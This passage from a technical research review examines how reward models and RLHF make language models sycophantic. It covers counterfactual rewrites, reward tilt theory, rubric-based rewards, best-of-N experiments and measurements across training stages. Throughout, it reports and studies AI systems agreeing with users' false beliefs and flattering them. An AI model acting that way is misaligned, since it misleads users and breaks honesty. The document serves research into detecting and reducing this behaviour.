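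Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. If the rewrites had changed only sentiment, ArmoRM's scores would have returned to their original distribution. They shifted, so the rewrites had also changed something else that affected the scores.

Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second rewrite, and leave out the original. Suppose a deferential tone raises the score by 0.4, and the first rewrite also polishes the text, which adds 0.5:

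| Original reply | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect estimated from one rewrite | Effect estimated from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 3.0 | 3.1 (plain) | 3.5 (deferential) | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain | 3.0 | 3.9 (deferential) | 3.5 (plain) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With one rewrite, the polish lowers the estimated effect of deference in the first row and raises it in the second. The two errors cancel if the data contain equal numbers of deferential and non-deferential replies. If 80% are deferential, the average estimate from one rewrite is 0.1. With two rewrites, both texts in the comparison are polished, so the estimate is correct in both rows.

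Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the property, and their influence on the score must add to the influence of everything else. They also recommend considering separate averages for replies that originally had the property and replies that didn't, because the effect can differ substantially between the two groups.

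Rewrites that change sycophancy can easily violate the assumption about direction. A rewriter that turns agreement into disagreement will often add an explanation, and one that turns disagreement into agreement will often delete it. If the explanation adds 0.3 to the reward, the estimated effect of agreement falls from 0.4 to 0.1, no matter how many times the researcher rewrites the responses. Comparing the average length of the two kinds of rewrite would detect this. Whether the lower estimate is an error depends on the research question, since candid replies in real use may also explain more.

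In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules instead of free-form rewriting to neutralise surface features such as formatting and verbosity. No simple rule, however, would turn a candid reply into a sycophantic one. They gave less weight to training pairs on which the reward model was sensitive to these edits. When they measured sensitivity only before training, the model's overall score on the RM-Bench benchmark was 66.4, lower than the 69.0 of ordinary training. When they kept measuring it during training, the score was 73.1, so a sensitivity measured at one checkpoint may not hold at a later one.

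### Testing explanations by adding and removing a behaviour

In these methods, the researcher chooses the property in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to read two scored responses and name behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. To test each explanation, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and score both again. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

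| Source of the explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2 Qwen 1.7B | RM-Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| RewardExplainer, best version | 48.4% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's explanations failed at least one of the test's two halves more than 60% of the time. Reading a reward model's high-scoring responses and naming what they have in common is therefore a poor way to learn what it rewards. Testing in only one direction is also too lenient. On FsfairX, 65.3% of the best version's explanations passed when the researchers only added the behaviour.

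Even the full test may be too easy to pass. The lower-scoring response in a pair scores low partly by chance, so almost any rewrite may raise its score, and almost any rewrite of the higher-scoring response may lower its score. The test counts both changes as successes. Adding and removing an irrelevant behaviour in the same responses would measure how often rewriting alone produces these changes. The success rates also pool every behaviour the explainer named, so they are evidence about the method rather than about sycophancy in these three reward models.

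### A fitted weight for sycophancy

Another approach is to build a reward out of named properties and examine the weight it places on sycophancy. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into a rubric of 329 separately scored items. Many items rarely applied to their prompts, so they worked with 89 of the items.

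Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate responses on these items and ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to predict each model's rankings. To score sycophancy, the grader compared a response with fresh responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, which is another edit to the prompt.

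The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so Gemma's positive weight shows that a judge may still reward a property it was instructed not to reward.

Each weight estimates the effect of one item with the other 88 held fixed, much as S does for one direction in a linear model, and it has similar problems. If sycophantic responses also tend to be warm, the sign of the weight may depend on whether the rubric has an item for warmth. The same language model produced both the scores and the rankings, so a mistake about which responses are sycophantic could affect both. The weight also describes a language model's rankings, not a neural reward model. The rubric reward agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with each other, but only for Gemma and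 Qwen, and only on prompts about helpfulness and harm.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested what happens to a policy when this weight changes. For each setting, they fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate response to every prompt. They then asked the model to rate a text on a five-point scale after the user claimed to like or dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This held even for arguments, although the training texts were all poems and mathematical solutions.

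This is good evidence that the reward influences the policy, but not that the original weight caused the sycophancy. The penalty also worked on GPT-OSS, whose fitted weight was already negative. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty has the same limitation.

In a related experiment, they switched a growing share of preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations and measured the effect on the trained policies. With ordinary neural reward models, the policies' job recommendations became more stereotyped as the share grew, and so did their film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric reward, the recommendations changed little, because no rubric item could record which gender a recommendation favoured. Training a policy in the planted-agreement experiment too would test whether S predicts the change in the policy.

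### Reward tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a policy against a reward should make it more sycophantic. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^{βr}, where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the optimisation is stronger, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

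Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree. Let m₁ be the average of e^{βr} over agreeing responses and m₀ its average over correcting ones. After optimisation, the share that agree is

$$p' = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1 - p)\, m_0}$$

Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this depends only on the average scores:

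$$p' - p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

The mean reward gap, Δ, is the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. A prompt has positive reward tilt if Δ is above zero. At a linear reward head, if v is the difference of means for those same responses, Δ equals S times the gap. This is another reason to report that number instead of the sign fraction.

The effect also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the starting policy agrees half the time and about 0.02 if it agrees 2% of the time. With the same tilt and β, the effect is less than a tenth as large in the second case.

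Under strong optimisation, the difference in mean reward can predict the wrong direction of change. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing responses score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 higher on average, which predicts that optimisation will increase agreement. If half the responses agree at the start, agreement rises to 51% at an optimisation strength of β = 0.1 but falls to 15% at β = 1, because the policy concentrates on the few corrections that score 5. A gradient or an edited pair near typical responses would not reveal this reversal.

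Shapira and colleagues attribute the tilt to the annotators' preferences. If the reward model fits those preferences exactly, Δ equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even if agreement usually wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09. The share of comparisons in which annotators chose the agreeing response therefore isn't enough to determine the sign of Δ.

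### How many prompts have positive tilt

To measure tilt, Shapira and colleagues used questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

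Roughly 30% to 40% of prompts had positive tilt. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

Δ includes the effect of correctness, so positive tilt isn't the same as a dependence on agreement. In the example with effects of 0.4 and 1.6, Δ is negative for every wrong user, although the score favours agreement. Conversely, if a reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one, Δ can be positive even if the user's opinion has no effect. Fein and colleagues excluded such questions from their regressive rates, but Shapira and colleagues calculated tilt only from the prompt with the opinion. Small reward models probably misscore many trivia answers, so some of the 30% to 40% may be due to such errors.

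Three other things could have affected the figure. Shapira and colleagues point out that the two instructions may also produce responses in different styles, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. In 1,817 of their prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so a positive tilt would be desirable. With 64 responses in each group, sampling noise alone will reverse the sign of some small gaps.

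### The change under optimisation

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model, which had been instruction-tuned but not trained on preferences. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's error more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt.

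Part of this result was inevitable, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. But the experiment also showed that a tilt measured on instructed responses from one model also held for the ordinary responses of another. This is useful because a developer could measure the tilt before training the policy.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The researchers compared the instruction-tuned model with a public version trained further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. But they measured the tilt with other open reward models, so this comparison doesn't test whether a particular reward model's tilt predicts how a policy trained on it with PPO will behave. The increase is also slightly surprising, because most prompts had negative tilt, and a simple count would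 suggest less sycophancy after training. Under the theory, sycophancy can still increase overall if the prompts with positive tilt have larger gaps, or if the starting policy was less certain on them.

They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the ideal case, the penalty is log(m₁/m₀)/β, or zero if m₀ is larger. The correction remains theoretical and requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

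### When sycophancy enters training

If so many prompts reward agreement with an error, preference training should be an important source of sycophancy. In the three open language models that Yang and colleagues followed through training, it mostly wasn't. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after instruction tuning and then after preference training:

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
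|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The preference data did lean towards sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen responses on average projected further along the model's sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs should favour the direction, so either this effect was weak or other differences between the responses outweighed it.

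The theory of reward tilt explains some of this pattern. SmolLM3 already agreed with 91.8% of opinions, so p(1 − p) was only 0.075 and preference training had little room to increase agreement. This limit can't explain the top row, where the rates were near 50% and p(1 − p) was close to its maximum. Preference training reduced sycophancy there in two of the three models, as we would expect if most of those prompts had negative tilt.

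Instruction tuning also used about 43 times as many examples as preference training for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo and 7 times as many for Tülu. But language models wrote much of the instruction data, and those models had gone through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences could have entered the data this way, and their experiment can't rule it out.

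The projections are weaker evidence than the benchmark results. Adding the sycophancy direction to OLMo's activations raised the judged sycophancy of its open-ended answers by 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4. The increases were 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu. The datasets with the highest projections also tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly represent a cheerful tone.

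OLMo's largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. There is no obvious reason for that reward to favour agreement. So training on a reward may change a policy's sycophancy even if tests find that the reward doesn't depend on sycophancy.

### Changing only the reward

Successive stages of training differ in data, method and objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a better controlled experiment. Copies of Llama 3.2 3B were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a language model judge that scored each response against a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. Only the rubric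 varied between copies.

None of the instructions for writing the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

After 1,000 training steps, policies trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The rate was higher with the emphasised rubric than with the opposite one for all 20 values. The average difference between the two grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

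This is the most direct evidence here that a reward favouring agreement makes a policy more sycophantic. The effect was small, even though the researchers selected values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also used only one small policy, and a judge with a rubric rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons.

People's preference for validating responses can reverse from one dataset to another. The same researchers measured how often people preferred the more validating response, minus how often they preferred the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

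### Comparing gradients with edited pairs

An accurate gradient should predict how much the score changes when a researcher edits a real text. But the agreeing reply's raw lead in score is the wrong number to compare with an S for agreement, because it also includes the effect of correctness.

Subtracting the same reply's lead under a prompt with no opinion removes correctness. In the running example, this leaves 0.4 whether the user is right or wrong. The full comparison could run as follows:

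1. Take 400 questions that played no part in fitting v, each with a right and a wrong answer written as plain statements. Write three prompts for each question: one with no opinion, one in which the user suggests the right answer, and one in which the user suggests the wrong answer.
2. Score both replies under all three prompts. The measured effect is the agreeing reply's lead with the opinion minus the same reply's lead without it.
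3. At a middle layer, compute S for both replies under each prompt with an opinion, average the two values and multiply by the gap. This is the predicted effect. At a linear head, S never varies, so there would be nothing to rank.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, the share of prompts on which their signs agree, and the average of each. Do this separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.
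5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random directions and with directions for other properties, such as length.

An invented example with four questions shows why the separate results matter:

| Users | Predicted effects | Measured effects | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | −1.00 | 2 of 4 |
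| All | | | 0.74 | 6 of 8 |

The combined correlation is high only because both effects are larger when the user is right. Among the prompts where the user is wrong, which matter most in a test of sycophancy, the gradient's ranking is exactly reversed.

Sign agreement should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of predicted effects and 90% of measured effects are positive, the signs will agree 82% of the time even if the two are unrelated. The rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so it would be perfect even if every prediction were ten times too small. The results should therefore include the averages too. The measured effects are also noisy. If two differently worded versions of the same edits give effects that correlate at 0.6, even a perfect prediction would be expected to correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6.

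When the gradient and the edits disagree, a finite step along v helps find the reason. If the step gives the same result as the edits, the direction is probably adequate and the gradient has failed because the score is nonlinear. If the step gives the same result as the gradient, v probably doesn't match what the edit changes in the activations.

None of the reward model studies discussed here made this comparison. Nadaf measured steering slopes and scored edited texts, but used different examples for each and only two sycophancy pairs. Fein and colleagues scored replies with and without a user's suggestion, and removed directions, but did not report gradients. Shapira and colleagues used only scores. The nearest precedent is CEBaB, which compared TCAV scores for text classifiers with the measured effects of editing the text.

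To predict what a policy will learn, v should instead come from replies to users who are wrong, without averaging out correctness. This is because optimisation responds to the agreeing reply's whole reward advantage over the alternative, including any reward it loses for being wrong. A researcher could sort prompts by the predicted effect along this direction and repeat the best-of-N experiment. If the gradient is as informative as the reward tilt, agreement should rise with N where the predicted effect is positive and fall where it is negative.
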